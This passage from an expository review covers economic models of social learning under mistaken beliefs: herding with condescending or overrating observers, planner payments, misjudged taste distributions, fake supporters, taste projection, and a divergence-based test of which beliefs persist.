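| 1 (correct) | 201 to 1 | 50% | 0 | 99.8% |
| 1.5 (slight underrating) | 60 to 1 | 8% | 0 | 93% |
| 2.5 (strong underrating) | 20 to 1 | under 0.1% | 0 | 0 |

The slightly condescending diners abandon 7 percent of right runs of this length, which correct diners would almost always keep. This does little harm, because a new run soon forms and one eventually lasts. The benefit is that they also abandon nearly all wrong runs before another hundred people have joined.

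Condescension leads a diner to make a worse choice than she could have. Suppose a hundred diners in a row have chosen A, and the next has a signal of 100 to 1 for B. She thinks the crowd's choices favor A by only 60 to 1, so she goes to B. But condescending diners would almost certainly have abandoned a wrong herd by then, so their unbroken run actually favors A by nearly 10,000 to 1, and the odds after including her signal are still almost 100 to 1 for A. Going to B is a mistake given what she has seen, but it reveals her strong signal, which would otherwise have stayed hidden, to everyone behind her. Arieli and colleagues suggest that mild condescension might persist because groups with this error learn faster. That argument seems to need competition between groups, since within a group the mistake hurts the person who makes it and helps those after her.

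For a related reason, Dasaratha and He's naive observers also did better in the long run when they gave each other less weight. Arieli and colleagues report that Bernardo and Welch found something similar in 2001, mostly by numerical analysis, in queues where a few overconfident people pay too little attention to public information.

When people greatly underrate how much others know, they never trust a crowd enough to stay with it. Even if almost everyone is choosing the better restaurant, someone with a misleading signal eventually goes to the other one, so both restaurants get infinitely many customers. Strong underrating thus has the same effect as the excessive suspicion of copying in Bohren's model.

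### Why overrating others resembles naive inference

Arieli and colleagues note that overrating others, like naive inference, can make wrong herds last forever even though signals of any strength occur. In both cases, people read too much into agreement. A naive observer does so because she overlooks the copying. The diner who overrates others knows that most of the hundred people followed the herd, but she reasons that if it were wrong, one of them would surely have had a signal strong enough to leave it. Because she exaggerates how often such signals occur, she takes the fact that nobody left as evidence with odds of 4,700 to 1. The run really justifies odds of only about 11 to 1, because people who overrate each other rarely leave a herd even when it is wrong. She then ignores private signals that should have changed her mind, as do those after her.

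Any degree of overrating makes a permanent wrong herd possible, because $\alpha/\tilde\alpha$ is then above 1, but slight overrating makes it rare. If diners think others' exponent is 0.9 when it is actually 1, a run of a hundred wrong choices has only about a 0.2% chance of lasting forever.

### Can a planner get the same benefit?

If a mistaken belief improves outcomes for a group, an organiser might try to get the benefit without the mistake. Brandl, Huang and Jain (2026), in *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning*, examine whether a planner can do this when people have a correct model and the planner sees the history of choices but not the private signals.

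A planner who could dictate how people respond to their signals could make them behave exactly like mildly condescending people. He would tell each person to leave the herd only when her contrary signal is strong enough that a mildly condescending person would leave. By Arieli and colleagues' theorem, the expected number of wrong choices is then finite for any $\alpha$. So the benefit comes from the behaviour, which doesn't require anyone to hold a false belief.

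The result changes if people choose for themselves. Brandl and colleagues let the planner decide how much of the history each person learns and offer payments for choosing one of the options. They prove that for $\alpha \ge 1$, where learning is inefficient without intervention, no combination of the two makes learning efficient if the expected total of the payments offered is finite.

Hiding information is not enough on its own. A person who learns a lot about earlier choices mostly follows them, so her choice reveals little, while a person who learns little reveals more but makes more mistakes. Hiding some of the history can still help. In one example, signals are right two times in three, apart from a tiny chance of a conclusive one. If everyone sees all earlier choices, people follow the first person, who is wrong about a third of the time. If the planner hides the first choice from the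 second person, the third can combine two independent choices with her own signal, and the chance of a wrong herd falls to about 7/27, or 26 percent.

Payments let people leave the herd on weaker private evidence. Suppose a right choice is worth 1 and the public odds are 99 to 1 for A. Without a payment, a diner chooses B only if her own signal favours B by more than 99 to 1. If the planner offers 0.9 for choosing B, she does so whenever her final probability for A is below 95 percent, which takes a signal of only about 5 to 1. When private beliefs are spread evenly, the chance that she chooses B rises from 0.03 percent to about 3 percent.

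But if she goes to A despite the offer, that is stronger evidence for A than before, so the next person needs a larger offer. Brandl and colleagues show that the offers must come arbitrarily close to 1, the full value of a right choice, infinitely often. Since few people accept them, a planner who can offer any amount can restore efficient learning while keeping his expected spending as low as he likes, provided the whole history is public.

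### How far the results depend on signal tails

Arieli and colleagues' condition compares only the tails of two distributions. Somebody who thinks highly of other people's ordinary judgement could therefore still count as condescending if they believe that others hardly ever have conclusive evidence. The theorem does not cover the case where the two exponents are equal but the distributions differ in other ways. Arieli and colleagues conjecture that learning may then be efficient or inefficient, depending on details of the distributions.

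More seriously, the theorem excludes the bell-shaped signals that many other models use. If signals have a mean of +1 in one state and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 2, the chance that a signal makes someone at least 99 percent sure of a particular state is about 1 in 100,000, the same as for a beta distribution with $\alpha = 3$. For 99.99 percent, the chance is about 1 in 100 billion with the beta distribution but less than 1 in $10^{18}$ with the bell-shaped one. The bell-shaped chance falls faster than any power of $q$, so these signals have no finite exponent, and the rule that the gap must be between 0 and 1 has no meaning for them. The rule also has no meaning for signals of limited strength, like those of the diners whose evidence is always 2 to 1.

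The proof by Brandl and colleagues has the same restriction. It covers only signals with a well-defined exponent, though the two tails may have different exponents as long as one of them is at least 1. They conjecture that the impossibility extends to all signals with thinner tails, including bell-shaped ones. They do not conjecture that the benefit of condescension also extends to those signals.

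The assumption about who keeps supplying new information also matters. In Bohren's model, the correct belief about copying lies strictly between the thresholds, so a small enough error in either direction does no lasting harm. In Arieli and colleagues' model, the correct belief is at the edge of the safe range, so overrating others' information even slightly makes permanent error possible. Bohren's loners reveal their signals at a constant rate however confident the watchers become, whereas in a queue of watchers new information comes only from rare strong signals and becomes scarcer as confidence grows. *Learning about informativeness* (2024) notes that even a small error about what other people want can also undo learning, and contrasts such results with the robustness that Bohren and Hauser found.

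## Misjudging what others want

In most of the models so far, everyone wants the same thing, so observers can be wrong only about what others know or whom they copy. But people's choices also depend on their tastes. A restaurant may be full because the food is good or because the neighbourhood likes that cuisine, so an observer who misjudges local tastes will misjudge the food.

Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2020), in *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning*, study people who are slightly wrong about how tastes vary. They find that in the long run even a tiny error can make everyone certain of the same state of the world, whatever the true state is.

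### Voters judging a candidate

One example is a political candidate whose competence, $\omega$, nobody can check until she takes office. Suppose $\omega$ can be any number from −2 to 2. Each voter has a type, $\theta$, which measures how much he shares her politics. He supports her if $\theta + \omega$ is above zero, based on what he believes about $\omega$. So a voter who dislikes her politics may still support her if he thinks she is very competent. If everyone is sure that her competence is $\omega$, the voter who is exactly undecided has type $\theta^*(\omega) = -\omega$, and everyone with a higher type supports her.

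Each voter gets one private signal about the candidate's competence at the start. In every later period, he decides whether to support her, then meets one other voter at random and sees what that voter has decided. Let $F(\theta)$ be the true share of voters with types up to $\theta$, and $\hat F(\theta)$ the share that all voters believe it to be. Voters also think that everyone else believes $\hat F$, and apart from any error in $\hat F$ they reason correctly. Frick and colleagues prove that if $\hat F = F$, almost everyone learns the truth, because a more competent candidate has more supporters in every period.

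Now suppose that types follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but voters think the standard deviation is 0.95. This error is small because, for any cutoff, the true and believed shares of voters with types below it differ by at most 1.2 percentage points.

The effect is easiest to see in a simplified version that Frick and colleagues use as a guide. After each round, voters see everyone's choices and adopt the level of competence that best explains them. Suppose the candidate's competence is 1 and early signals have led everyone to believe this. Then 84.1 percent of voters support her, but they expected 85.4 percent because they underestimate how many people hold views far from the middle. They would expect 84.1 percent if her competence were 0.95, so they adopt that estimate. In the next round 82.9 percent support her, and they lower their estimate to 0.90.

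Each round multiplies the estimate by 0.95, so it falls below 0.5 after 14 rounds and below 0.1 after 45. If the candidate's competence is −1, the estimate rises towards zero in the same way. Whatever her true competence, voters end up certain that it is 0, because they treat each change in support as new information about her when it only reflects their own last change of mind.

### Why the truth drops out

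A belief in some state $\hat\omega$ can last only if

$$\hat F(\theta^*(\hat\omega)) = F(\theta^*(\hat\omega)).$$

The left side is the share of non-supporters that voters expect once everyone is certain of $\hat\omega$, and the right side is the share they see. If the two differ, another state explains the observations better and beliefs move towards it, except at the two ends of the range, where there may be no better state.

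This condition does not depend on the true state, because once everyone is nearly certain, private signals from the first period no longer affect what anyone does. Choices then depend only on types and beliefs, so watching other people reveals nothing more about the candidate. Frick and colleagues describe such learning as decoupled from the true state.

Voters with a correct model also end up in this position, but it does them no harm. The two sides of their condition are equal for every $\hat\omega$, so any belief can last, and they keep the true belief that the early signals led them to. With the wrong standard deviation, the condition becomes $\Phi(-\hat\omega/0.95) = \Phi(-\hat\omega)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. This holds only if $\hat\omega = 0$.

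At that point half of voters support the candidate, as everyone expects. In the long run, even a voter who kept perfect records would therefore have no reason to doubt his model.

### How long it takes

In the full model, a voter weighs all the choices he has seen, not only those in the latest round, so the drift is far slower. Under Frick and colleagues' approximation for late periods, an estimate of 1 falls to 0.5 after roughly 800,000 times as many periods as have already passed. If voters thought the standard deviation was 0.5, the multiple would be about 2.4. Both errors lead to the same final belief, but with a small error, reaching it may take longer than any real group has.

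Frick and colleagues acknowledge that a slight error changes beliefs only slightly at any fixed date. They care less about the formal discontinuity in the limit than about the finding that a small error can do great harm. In the example, that harm requires people to watch each other for an extremely long time without new evidence of their own.

### Three theorems

The first theorem generalises the example. For any true distribution of types and any state, there is a believed distribution, arbitrarily close to the true one, that makes almost everyone certain of that state regardless of the truth. In the example, if voters think the average type is −0.05 instead of 0, and still think the standard deviation is 0.95, their final belief is 1 instead of 0. If they think the average is −0.1, it is 2. They slightly underestimate how much the public likes the candidate's politics, so they attribute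 too much of her support to competence.

Observers with a correct model could never end up like this, because it would violate the bound on how often they can be confident and wrong. Only particular errors have effects this severe. In one kind, the believed distribution of types crosses the true one exactly once over the relevant range, from below. In another, the two distributions never cross in that range, and everyone becomes certain of the highest or the lowest state.

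The second theorem covers other errors, provided both distributions are smooth in a certain technical sense. The range of possible states then splits into finitely many intervals, and for every true state in a given interval, almost everyone becomes certain of the same state. Two candidates of somewhat different competence may therefore end up with identical reputations, while two who differ only slightly may end up with very different ones.

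For example, suppose voters think the standard deviation is 1.05. In the simplified version, each round multiplies the estimate by 1.05, so they become certain that any candidate slightly above 0 is a 2 and any candidate slightly below is a −2. Frick and colleagues conjecture that the same happens in the full model. They cite studies in which people underestimate how unequal wealth is but overestimate how polarised political attitudes are. Voters in this example therefore seem more likely to overestimate variety, which makes their opinions extreme.

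According to the third theorem, if the number of possible states is finite, almost everyone still learns the truth when the error is below some level, but this level shrinks to zero as the number of states grows. Suppose competence can only be one of nine values from −2 to 2, half a point apart, and everyone correctly believes it is 1. Voters expect 85.4 percent support and see 84.1 percent. If they believed the next value down, 0.5, they would expect 70.1 percent, which fits much worse, so they keep the correct belief. If the values were 0.01 apart, their estimate would slide to about 0.1.

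Frick and colleagues conclude that vague information can be better than precise information. People can learn less from a consumer agency's coarse rating of a product's safety than from its full findings, but small mistakes about what others want are less likely to spoil what they do learn. If people understood each other perfectly, the agency should publish everything it knows.

### Fake supporters

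Some people praise a candidate or a product only because someone pays them to. Frick and colleagues model them as people with types so high that they always choose the same action. If everyone knows how many there are, they have no effect in the long run. But if people underestimate their share even slightly, almost everyone becomes certain that the product has the highest possible quality, whatever its true quality.

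Suppose 10 in every 100 people who comment on the candidate are fake supporters, but everyone thinks only 8 are. Her competence is 0, and everyone initially believes this. Half of the 90 genuine voters support her, which makes 55 supporters including the fake ones. Observers subtract 8 and attribute the other 47 to 92 genuine voters. That is 51.1 percent, slightly more than the half they would expect at a competence of 0, so they raise their estimate of her competence. More genuine voters then support her in the next round, and observers raise their estimate again.

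In each round of the simplified version, the share of genuine voters who seem to withhold support is multiplied by 90/92. After about 140 rounds, everyone is certain that her competence is 2. Observers then expect 97.91 percent support and see 97.95 percent, and this tiny mismatch remains because no higher state is available.

If people overestimate the share of fake supporters, their estimate of the state falls to the bottom of the range, so too much suspicion is as damaging as too much trust. If there are both fake supporters and fake critics, and people underestimate both, their final belief can settle on a fixed state in the middle.

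Errors about whom one meets have similar effects. If supporters are more visible than non-supporters and people slightly underestimate the difference, they become certain that the state is the highest one possible. People may also mostly meet others like themselves and underestimate how strong this tendency is. In an example from Frick and colleagues, people's final beliefs then depend on their type but not on the truth, so those who share the candidate's politics also end up thinking she is more competent than others do.

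Well-informed people can help correct the rest. Suppose some voters know the true distribution of types and also know exactly how many others are mistaken about it. Frick and colleagues show that these informed voters learn the truth. Because their choices continue to depend on the truth, the mistaken voters also end up close to it, as long as their error about the distribution is small enough.

But the informed voters must get the number of mistaken voters exactly right. Let $\alpha$ be the true share of mistaken voters and $\hat\alpha$ the share the informed voters believe in. Let $s_M$ and $s_I$ be the proportions of mistaken and informed voters who support the candidate. The actual level of support differs from what informed voters expect by

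$$(\alpha - \hat\alpha)(s_M - s_I).$$

If $\hat\alpha$ is even slightly wrong, this is zero only when the two groups behave alike, which means that they hold the same belief. The mistaken voters can settle only on a belief that meets their own condition, so the informed voters settle on it too. They do so even though they know what everyone wants, because they misjudge how many others know it.

### Assuming that others share one's tastes

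Errors about others' tastes are often systematic, because people tend to think that others are like them. *Taste Projection in Models of Social Learning* (Gagnon-Bartsch, 2016) reviews the evidence. On 32 of 34 questions in a 1977 study by Ross, Greene and House, people who answered yes gave higher estimates of how many others would say yes than people who answered no. That alone does not show a mistake, since a person who knows little about others can reasonably treat her own answer as one piece of evidence. But in a 1994 study by Krueger and Clement, people gave their own answer nearly twice the weight they gave to an anonymous other person's.

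Gagnon-Bartsch calls this tendency taste projection and adds it to a model in which investors arrive in groups and see all earlier choices. They choose between companies A and B without knowing which is safer. Some investors want the safer company, and the rest want the riskier one because it may earn more. Signals can be of any strength, and investors with a correct model would all learn which company is safer. Investors who project their tastes overestimate how many others share their aim, and think that everyone agrees with their estimate.

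When an investor is nearly certain which company is safer, she can explain an unexpected choice by supposing either that the buyer wanted something different or that the buyer had strong evidence that the market is wrong. If she thinks that 90 percent of investors want safety but only 75 percent buy the company she considers safer, differences in taste can't explain all the other purchases. She concludes that some buyers had evidence, and becomes less confident. Gagnon-Bartsch shows that certainty can last only if every investor sees more people than she expected make the choice she thinks most people prefer.

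The results depend on how strongly people project their own aims onto others. Suppose that 75 percent of investors want safety. Those who do think the share is 90 percent, and the others think it is 60 percent, so both groups correctly believe that most investors want safety. If everyone is certain that A is safer, 75 percent buy A. The safety-seekers expected 90 percent, so they begin to suspect that A is risky and move to B. Once B is the popular choice, everyone becomes certain that B is safer, and the safety-seekers then begin to doubt B for the same reason.

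The cycle continues because no set of firm beliefs can last. The two groups could escape it only by becoming certain of opposite things, the safety-seekers that A is safer and the others that it is riskier. Everyone would then buy A. But the others think that 60 percent of investors want safety, so they would expect most people to buy B, and seeing nobody do so would undermine their certainty. In some cases, investors believe the falsehood about as much of the time as the truth, and choose worse on average than if they had followed their own signals.

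Suppose instead that the minority projects more strongly and thinks only 40 percent of investors want safety. Each group then thinks its own aim is the more common one, and the two groups can stay certain of opposite things. The safety-seekers are certain that A is safer and expect 90 percent of investors to buy it. The others are certain that A is riskier and expect 60 percent to buy it for that reason. Both groups see everyone buying A, which confirms what each believes. Gagnon-Bartsch proves that strong projection always leads to such a herd. If many people act in each round, the majority is right and the minority is certain of something false.

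This is entrenched disagreement, but it does not show in anyone's behaviour. An outsider who sees every investor buy A would think they agree about A. Investors who reason correctly but are unsure how common each aim is could also disagree permanently, but they would never become certain of opposite states.

Projection also distorts judgements of quality. Suppose people know that one restaurant is Brazilian and another Argentinian, but not how good either is. People who prefer Brazilian food overestimate how many others share their taste, so when the Brazilian restaurant is only moderately busy, they conclude that it isn't very good. People who prefer Argentinian food expected it to be emptier, so they conclude that it must be excellent.

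Gagnon-Bartsch and Rosato (2024), in *Quality Is in the Eye of the Beholder*, study the same bias in a market where buyers infer quality from how much others bought and what they paid. A monopolist can exploit the bias by starting with a high price, which makes later buyers think the product is better, and then lowering the price, so that more people buy than should.

The 2016 model has only two possible states and assumes people never suspect that others have a different view of how common each taste is. Gagnon-Bartsch also considers investors who revise their own view of how common each taste is. If they still neglect this difference in perspective, the evidence can make their error worse. When many early investors choose A, each group may take this as a sign that most people share its taste.

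### When observers know about the reward

People may also back a view because they gain from being seen to back it. For example, someone who signs a statement on AI risk may expect colleagues to approve. An observer who knows this should discount the endorsement, but has to judge by how much. In *Inference from biased polls*, Brownback, Burke and Gagnon-Bartsch ran an experiment in which people predicted others' behaviour from unpaid answers that tended to make respondents look more virtuous than they were. The predictors were reasonably sceptical of these answers, but they did not adjust their scepticism to the direction or size of the exaggeration on each question.

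Gradwohl, Hillman and Spruk (2026), in *Moral Inversion*, ask what happens if observers know the exact size of the reward and reason correctly. Their subject is public agreement that blames the victim of a harm, as when many French people condemned Dreyfus as a traitor while the real spy went free. People act one after another, and each endorses one of two accounts, H or L. Being right is worth 1, and endorsing L earns an extra reward $v$ whether or not it is true. Everyone has the same reward and knows it. A person therefore endorses H only if her odds in its favour are at least

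$$k = \frac{1+v}{1-v}.$$

With a reward of 1/4, $k$ is 5/3, so she must be at least 62.5 percent sure of H. Everyone behaves exactly as they would with no reward and starting odds of 5 to 3 for L.

The reward makes L more attractive to endorse, but it makes each endorsement of L weaker evidence, because people with some evidence for H also endorse it. Gradwohl and colleagues show that the first effect is usually stronger. Suppose that both accounts are equally likely at the start and no signal favors either one by more than 3 to 1. Without a reward, everyone eventually endorses L in 25 percent of the cases in which H is true. With a reward of 1/4, this rises to 50 percent. The opposite error, agreement on H when L is true, falls from 25 to 10 percent.

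The reward also makes agreement on L less reliable. When everyone endorses L, it is true 75 percent of the time without the reward and 64 percent of the time (9 in 14) with it. Observers know this, so they are 64 percent confident in L. An outsider who saw the same endorsements but did not know about the reward would be 75 percent sure. A wrong consensus can form even when observers are not gullible, but these observers never become certain of it, unlike people who misjudge the number of fake supporters.

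The result holds if weak private signals are more common than strong ones, but Gradwohl and colleagues also give an example where a larger reward improves learning. Each person in the example has a test that is 90 percent accurate with probability 5/7 and 75 percent accurate otherwise. With a reward of 3/7, the first person endorses L only if her test favours L. Her endorsement is therefore 6-to-1 evidence for L, and everyone after her endorses L too.

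If the reward rises to 7/13, she also endorses L when a 75 percent test favours H. Her endorsement then favours L by only 2.6 to 1, so the next person still pays attention to his own test, and agreement on L usually needs more evidence than before. The chance that everyone endorses L when H is true falls from 16.3 to 15.6 percent, and the reliability of agreement on L rises from 85.7 to 86.3 percent. These gains are small, and too large a reward reverses them. With a reward of 3/4, false agreement on L is more common than with 3/7, and agreement on L is less reliable.

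## When a small error about others does large damage

Two earlier results seem to conflict. Watchers who slightly misjudge how many others copy still learn the truth, but voters who slightly misjudge how political tastes vary become certain of the same thing whatever the truth is. Bohren and Hauser's test helps explain the difference because it identifies which beliefs can last under a given wrong model.

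### Measuring how badly a prediction fits

The test uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If a share $p(x)$ of people choose option $x$ and a hypothesis predicted the share $q(x)$, the divergence is

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The average base-2 log of the ratio of actual to predicted shares is zero when the prediction is exactly right and positive otherwise. Suppose two thirds of diners go to restaurant A and a hypothesis predicted one third. Choices of A are twice as common as predicted, so each contributes +1, and choices of B are half as common, so each contributes −1. On average, then, each diner provides 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 of a unit of evidence, in base-2 log odds, against the hypothesis and in favor of one that predicted the shares correctly. After thirty diners the total is about 10, or odds of 1,000 to 1.

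The divergence is largest when a hypothesis treats common events as rare. Suppose a hypothesis is wrong by 40 percentage points about the share of diners who go to B. The divergence is 0.74 bits if it predicted 10% and the true share is 50%, but 0.53 bits if it predicted 50% and the true share is 10%.

### Which beliefs can last

Certainty in a state can last if the choices it leads to fit that state better than the other under the learner's model. Let $p$ be the actual shares once everyone who learns from others is certain of a state, and $q_A$ and $q_B$ the shares her model predicts if A or B is better. Each choice she sees then changes her log odds for A by an average of

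$$\gamma = D(p \,\|\, q_B) - D(p \,\|\, q_A).$$

Certainty about A can last if $\gamma$ is positive when everyone is certain of A, and certainty about B can last if $\gamma$ is negative when everyone is certain of B.

The test reproduces the earlier results for Bohren's diners, half of them watchers and half loners, when signals are right two times in three and A is better. If all the watchers are at B, two thirds of diners choose B. A naive watcher, who thinks everyone is a loner, expects two thirds at B if B is better and one third if A is better. The divergences are 0 and 1/3, so the false belief fits perfectly and can last. The true belief also passes the test. When the watchers are at A, five sixths of diners choose A, which is closer to the two thirds a naive watcher expects if A is better than to the one third expected if B is better.

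A watcher who thinks that nine people in ten are watchers never settles on either restaurant. When the herd is at A, one diner in six goes to B. She expected one in thirty if A is better and one in fifteen if B is better. Both figures are too low, but one in fifteen is closer (the divergences are 0.21 and 0.08), so she loses confidence in A. When the herd is at B, she loses confidence in B for the same reason.

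Checking the two certain beliefs is enough, although people's choices also depend on every belief in between. From any starting point, a long run of one action may bring people close to certainty, and the average drift may then keep them there forever. A belief that passes the test is a case of the equilibrium that Esponda and Pouzo (2016) define for games in general in *Berk–Nash Equilibrium*. In this equilibrium, each person acts optimally given her belief, and her belief fits the resulting observations as well as any that she considers possible.

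The test also shows that a bias can be harmless when people learn alone but harmful when they learn from each other. Bohren and Hauser consider people who react to each signal as if they had received it several times. Someone who learns only from her own signals still reaches the truth, because she exaggerates the evidence for and against by the same factor. But if most people learn from each other's choices among four graded actions, a strong enough overreaction makes beliefs cycle. This happens because people who are nearly certain overreact more to the rare choices that contradict their belief than to the common ones that confirm it.

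### Why small errors are sometimes harmless

When watchers have a correct model, the truth passes the test comfortably. In the example with half watchers, a typical diner adds about 0.10 to a correct watcher's log odds for A when the herd is at A, and about 0.12 when the herd is at B. A slight change to her model changes these numbers only slightly, so they stay positive. Bohren and Hauser prove that this holds throughout their setting, so people with nearly correct models learn the truth with probability 1.

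They also prove that two settings with similar wrong models have the same possible long-run outcomes, apart from borderline cases. So a researcher who measures a bias slightly wrong will usually still predict the right outcome. A person whose own model is nearly correct learns the truth even if other people's models are very wrong, as long as she has roughly the right idea of how they behave.

A crowd whose members are naive to different degrees can do better than a uniformly naive crowd with the same average. Suppose that 30 percent of people are loners and signals are right three times in four. If watchers all think that more than 48 percent are loners, they can become certain of a falsehood. This can happen if everyone thinks 60 percent are loners, but not if half of the watchers think 40 percent and the other half 80 percent. The less naive half abandons a wrong herd, and the more naive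 half then follows because it takes choices almost at face value. A planner who measured only the average error would therefore intervene too often. The advantage disappears if some people underestimate copying and others overestimate it.

### Where the safety margin disappears

The theorem guarantees some margin for error, but that margin may be too small to be useful. If only one diner in a hundred is a loner, a typical diner adds about 0.0015 to a correct watcher's log odds when the herd is right, instead of 0.10. With no loners, the margin vanishes as people become certain. Nearly everyone in a queue of watchers then follows the herd whichever restaurant is better, so both hypotheses predict almost the same choices. Even a tiny error can then decide which hypothesis fits better.

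Bohren and Hauser rule this out by assuming that for each state, some action is more likely in that state than in the other, whatever people currently believe. The loners ensure this. *Belief Convergence under Misspecified Learning*, a later paper by Frick, Iijima and Ishii, develops methods for a wider range of settings. It orders models by how accurately they predict, which recovers part of the standard proof that beliefs settle. According to Bohren and Hauser, an earlier version covered settings with finitely many states where actions need not stay informative, and found that people who learn the truth with a correct model may fail to do so with a slightly wrong one. With only two states, Arieli and colleagues' diners can likewise stay in a wrong herd forever if they overrate each other even slightly.

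Learning among voters who misjudge the spread of political tastes is fragile for a different reason. These voters get no new evidence about the candidate after the first period, so their later learning is no longer tied to the truth, but they still expect different levels of competence to produce different levels of support. A voter considering whether the candidate's competence is 0.5 assumes that, if it were, everyone would have discovered this by now. Voters who make a small error can therefore still learn the truth if the possible levels of competence are far apart, but not if competence can take any value.

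| Setting | Do private signals keep affecting choices? | Possible states | Effect of a very small error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watchers and loners | Yes, at a steady rate | Two | None in the long run |
| Watchers only | Less and less as confidence grows | Two | Can make a wrong herd permanent |
| Voters | No, not in the long run | A few | None in the long run |
| Voters | No, not in the long run | A continuous range | Can make everyone certain of the same state, whatever the truth |

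New evidence limits the damage, as an invented variation on the voter example shows. As before, the candidate's competence is 1, and voters think the standard deviation of types is 0.95 when it is 1. In the simplified version, their estimate slides to 0. Now suppose that one voter in ten ignores the others and judges the candidate from accurate evidence of his own. The estimate then settles at about 0.63, so a 5 percent error about the spread of tastes still produces a 37 percent error about competence. A smaller error now does less damage. If voters think the standard deviation is 0.99, the estimate settles at about 0.90, whereas without the independent voters it would still slide to 0.

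### Unbiased people in a biased crowd

A person can interpret her own evidence perfectly and still be misled because she doesn't know that others are biased. In Bohren and Hauser's example, some people slant every signal towards one state.

Suppose that A is the better restaurant, one diner in ten is a loner, and loners who read their signals correctly choose the better restaurant three times in four. Biased diners lean towards B. They go to A only if a correct reading of their signal would put the probability that B is better below about 18 percent, rather than below 50 percent. So only 32 percent of biased loners choose A.

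An unbiased watcher who doesn't know about the bias expects 75 percent of loners to choose A if A is better and 25 percent if B is. A biased watcher expects the same, because he thinks his reading is correct and everyone shares it. The two therefore draw the same conclusions from any queue. With this strength of bias, the fit test implies that all watchers learn the truth if fewer than about 48 percent of diners are biased. If more than about 68 percent are, all watchers, including the unbiased, become certain that B is better. If the share is in between, their beliefs cycle.

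Unbiased people also influence biased watchers and, if their share is large enough, lead them to the better restaurant. Bohren and Hauser find that if 80 percent of people are unbiased, everyone learns the truth no matter how biased the rest are.

### Entrenched disagreement

In the crowd with biased diners, both kinds of watcher expect the same choices, so they always agree. Watchers who expect different choices can see the same queue and become certain of opposite states. The clearest case in Bohren and Hauser involves level-k reasoners. Level-1 diners follow their own signals, level-2 diners are naive, and level-3 diners think that nearly everyone is level 2 and a tiny share are level 1.

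Suppose that level-2 diners are certain that A is better. A level-3 diner thinks that nearly everyone else is level 2 and would go to A whichever is better, so she learns almost nothing from choices of A. But she thinks a choice of B must come from one of the few level-1 diners, so she counts it as a full signal for B. She expects very few such choices but sees many, so she becomes certain that B is better even if most people are at A. Like the watcher who suspects too much copying, she discounts only the majority's choices.

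So a level-3 diner always moves away from whatever the level-2 diners believe, and the two groups can never agree permanently. Level-2 diners stay certain only if more than half of all diners, including the level-3 diners, choose the option that level-2 diners believe is better. The next table shows this for the case where A is better and signals are right two times in three.

| Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Long-run result |
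|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 10% | Level 2 is certain of A and level 3 is certain of B |
| 20% | 70% | 10% | The two groups are certain of opposite states, and early luck decides which group is right |
| 10% | 20% | 70% | Beliefs never settle |

In the first row, level-3 diners are always wrong because they correct for copying that hardly exists. Level-2 diners do well there because most people really are acting on their own signals. In the last row, level-2 diners never settle, although naive watchers always become certain of something when they are the only ones who learn from others. The level-2 diners do not know that level-3 diners exist, but they follow the majority that level-3 diners create, and the level-3 diners then move away again.

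Two towns with correct models may herd at different restaurants, but each herd rests on only a few signals, so one good public report can bring the towns together. Bohren and Hauser point out that this is harder when the models are wrong, because each group's confidence keeps growing. A report that would settle the disagreement early on may have no visible effect later.

### Whether people give up a wrong model

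In all of these results, people keep the same model throughout. Esponda and Pouzo's distinction between two origins of wrong models suggests that some people could change theirs more easily than others. Someone who knowingly simplified a hard problem can return to the fuller version if the simple one fails, whereas someone with an unnoticed bias has no fuller version in mind. Evidence alone can't supply one, because a purely Bayesian learner can never give weight to an explanation of the data that she ruled out at the start, as Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023) note in *Which misspecifications persist*.

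A learner might still compare her model with a rival and switch. In a theory by Cuimin Ba that Bohren and Hauser describe, she switches only if the rival fits much better. By that standard, the watcher who overestimates copying would soon switch. The naive watcher in a wrong herd would not, because the choices around her match what she expects, so in this example the data cannot reveal the error that produces lasting false certainty. Limited attention is another reason researchers give for the survival of wrong models, since even a large mismatch changes nothing if people don't look for it.

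Competition may not weed out wrong models. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) studies games between pairs of players, where models spread if their users earn more. It finds that a wrong model can spread among people with a correct one. One example is the belief that the outcome depends only on one's own action.

Suppose two firms choose how much to produce, production costs nothing, and the price is the size of the market, 12, minus their total output. If both firms have a correct model, each produces 4 and earns 16. Now suppose one firm believes that the price is half of the market size minus its own output, and infers the market size from the prices it sees. It produces 6, its rival responds with 3, and the price is 3, which confirms its belief that the market size is 12. It earns 18. If the market size were 20, the firm would infer that too and produce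 10. A firm that always produced 6 would then earn less than one with a correct model.

This error raises a firm's profit because the rival responds to it. If every firm held the belief, each would produce 4.8 and earn about 11.5. A newcomer with a correct model would then earn about 13, so the error would not spread to every firm. He and Libgober also find the reverse pattern, in which an error hurts when it is rare and helps when it is common. In a restaurant queue, other people's choices don't affect how good a diner's meal is, so being wrong gives her no such advantage.

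### Paying to read the crowd correctly

If wrong models don't disappear on their own, people may be able to learn better ones. In *Learning to Unlearn* (Fedyaeva, Lukyanov and Tollié, 2025), each person in a queue can pay for education before she chooses. Without it, she reads the earlier choices naively. Education lets her read them correctly and, in some versions, also gives her a better signal of her own. Everyone can see who paid.

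Reading the crowd correctly has no value by itself in an ordinary herd. If ten uneducated diners are at restaurant B and signals are right two times in three, a naive newcomer is far too confident in B, while one who reads the crowd correctly is 80 percent confident. Both choose B, so nobody would pay for the correction, and a wrong herd would continue.

Now suppose education also provides a signal that is right nine times in ten. Following it gives a 90 percent chance of a good choice, compared with 80 percent for following the herd. If a right choice is worth 1, education is therefore worth 0.1. If its cost varies evenly between 0 and 0.5 from person to person, one diner in five pays for it. When the herd is wrong, nine in ten of those who pay leave it, so each newcomer has an 18 percent chance of breaking the herd, and it takes between five and six newcomers on average to break it. A subsidy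 of 0.1 doubles that chance and halves the average wait.

The first departure also makes it valuable to read the choices correctly. A correct observer now has odds of 4 to 1 for B from the herd and 9 to 1 for A from the educated diner, so she favours A. A naive observer still sees ten choices of B against one of A, and if she follows the herd she has only a 31 percent chance of a good choice. Education is therefore worth more than its highest cost, and everyone pays for it.

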